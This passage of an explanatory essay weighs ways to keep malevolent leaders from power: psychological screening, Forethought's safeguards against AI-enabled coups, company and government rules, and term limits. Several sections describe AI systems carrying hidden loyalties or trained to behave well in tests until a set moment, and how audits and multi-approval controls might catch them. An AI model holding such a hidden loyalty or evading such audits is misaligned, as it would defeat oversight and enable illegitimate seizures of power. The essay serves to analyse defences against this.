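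80,000 Hours mentions the idea of making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office. Whoever ran the test would have a veto over elections. Iran's Guardian Council, which decides who is fit to stand for president, approved only seven of the 592 people who registered for the 2021 election. Publishing the test results and letting voters decide would be less dangerous, although many voters would ignore the results out of party loyalty.

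In an autocracy, where a test for malevolent traits would be most useful, the ruler would appoint the testers. They would never fail him, and he could use the test against his rivals or even to find callous recruits for the secret police. The best opportunity to introduce a test might come just after a ruler's death, when his possible successors fear one another and none of them controls the testers yet. Stalin's heirs were in that position in 1953, but they had all helped with his purges, so they probably would not have agreed to be tested.

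Screening seems most practical for company jobs, because nobody has a right to be a chief executive. Althaus and Baumann think it would be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments did it. They would also screen the people whose feedback is used to train very powerful AI. Boards may be reluctant, since a ruthless executive can be good for profits, and a founder who controls the board can refuse to be screened.

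### Spreading control of AI

Forethought's proposals against AI-enabled coups would restrain any leader, whatever their character. One proposal is to design military AI so that no single person can command enough of it to seize power. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, and a judge might also have a veto.

If three officials have to approve an illegal order and each has a 30% chance of agreeing, all three will agree less than 3% of the time. If the president has picked them for their loyalty and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, that rises to 73%. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on who appoints the officials. Requiring more approvals also slows down a genuine defence, which gives an army a reason to bypass them in a crisis.

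AI that puts the law above a leader's orders is little help where the leader makes the law. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, but even there, some steps towards a coup may be legal. For example, building a hidden loyalty into an AI system might not break any law, so developers would need a separate rule against it. Other steps look like ordinary lobbying or security work until someone reviews many requests together. Forethought wants companies to keep records of how their AI is used, which would make such a review possible.

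If the leading AI companies were merged into one national project, an army could no longer protect itself by buying AI from several developers. Outsiders might then know too little to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties, and any AI the project used to check them could have the same loyalties.

Auditors can't rely on a system's behaviour in tests, because someone may have trained it to behave well until a particular moment. Forethought wants them to see the training data, the code and the history of changes to both. A company could also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. This would expose later tampering but not a loyalty trained into the model. To prevent such loyalties, different teams would control different stages of development, and even the chief executive would have to obey the security rules.

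Sharing access to the strongest AI would stop a small group from having it to themselves, but it can also give dangerous tools to malevolent people. If 2% of people are malevolent, a random group of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Forethought would therefore vary access according to what the AI can do. It would widely share AI that is good at political strategy, including with every major party, and give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems. Military AI would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

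Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes that leaders will accept them early, while nobody knows who would otherwise gain power. That uncertainty might persuade a cautious politician, but it would not persuade a narcissist who is sure he will win.

### What companies and governments have adopted

AI companies have adopted some of these ideas voluntarily. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution under which its Claude models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the uses they should never support. Each company wrote its own rules and can change them, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some of its specialised models. Anthropic is also willing to have outside evaluators work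 inside the company, but this too is voluntary.

Contracts can limit how governments use a company's AI, but governments can push back. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Some binding rules exist, though lawmakers wrote them mainly with other dangers in mind. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to admit outside auditors. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes,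 which leaves out the systems that would matter most in a coup.

The US Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. One person's judgement could satisfy that, so the policy does not protect against a commander who wants to seize power. A defence secretary can also change it, because it is departmental policy rather than law.

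### Rules about when leaders leave

A fixed term removes a dangerous leader without anyone having to recognise the danger. Mexico's ruling party held power from 1929 to 2000, for most of that time without fair elections. Yet from 1934, eleven presidents in a row each served a single six-year term and left office. The outgoing president usually chose the next one, so ambitious colleagues had a reason to wait their turn instead of plotting.

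The rule limited how long a bad president could stay in office but not what he did while there. Under Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, troops killed student protesters in Mexico City in 1968. He left on schedule in 1970, but his successor, Luis Echeverría, had been his interior minister during the killings.

With advanced AI, a term limit would work only if the AI systems obeyed whoever held the office. If they obeyed a particular president instead, that president would still command the army after the term ended.

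### If tests fail or power corrupts

Whether screening or limits would do more good depends partly on how often power corrupts ordinary people. The table uses the earlier example, in which 9% of new rulers have high dark traits and all of those become brutal if unrestrained. In the table, limits halve every ruler's chance of becoming brutal. All the figures are illustrative.

| Share of rulers who become brutal | If power corrupts 2% of the others | If power corrupts 20% of the others |
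|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 11% | 27% |
| Test that catches 80% of malevolent people | 4% | 22% |
| Test that catches 20% of malevolent people | 10% | 26% |
| Limits on power | 5% | 14% |
| Limits and the better test | 2% | 11% |

If power rarely corrupts, the better test helps slightly more than limits on rulers. If power often corrupts, about nine in ten of the rulers who pass that test and then become brutal did not have high levels of dark traits for it to detect. A test that skilled liars can pass helps little in either case.

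Limits on a leader's power have a similar weakness, because the people who hold the vetoes and run the audits may also be malevolent or become corrupt. It helps if different bodies appoint them and if they also serve limited terms. Checking a leader's conduct throughout their time in office is more useful than a single test at the start.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that democracy and the separation of powers may already be among the best protections. They still favour research on tests, partly because so many people already work on promoting democracy. But psychologists who study hiring have long tried to stop applicants from faking, so the easy discoveries may be gone. For a test to work, an institution that the leader couldn't control would also have to run it, so a country would need some limits on power before it could screen its leaders.
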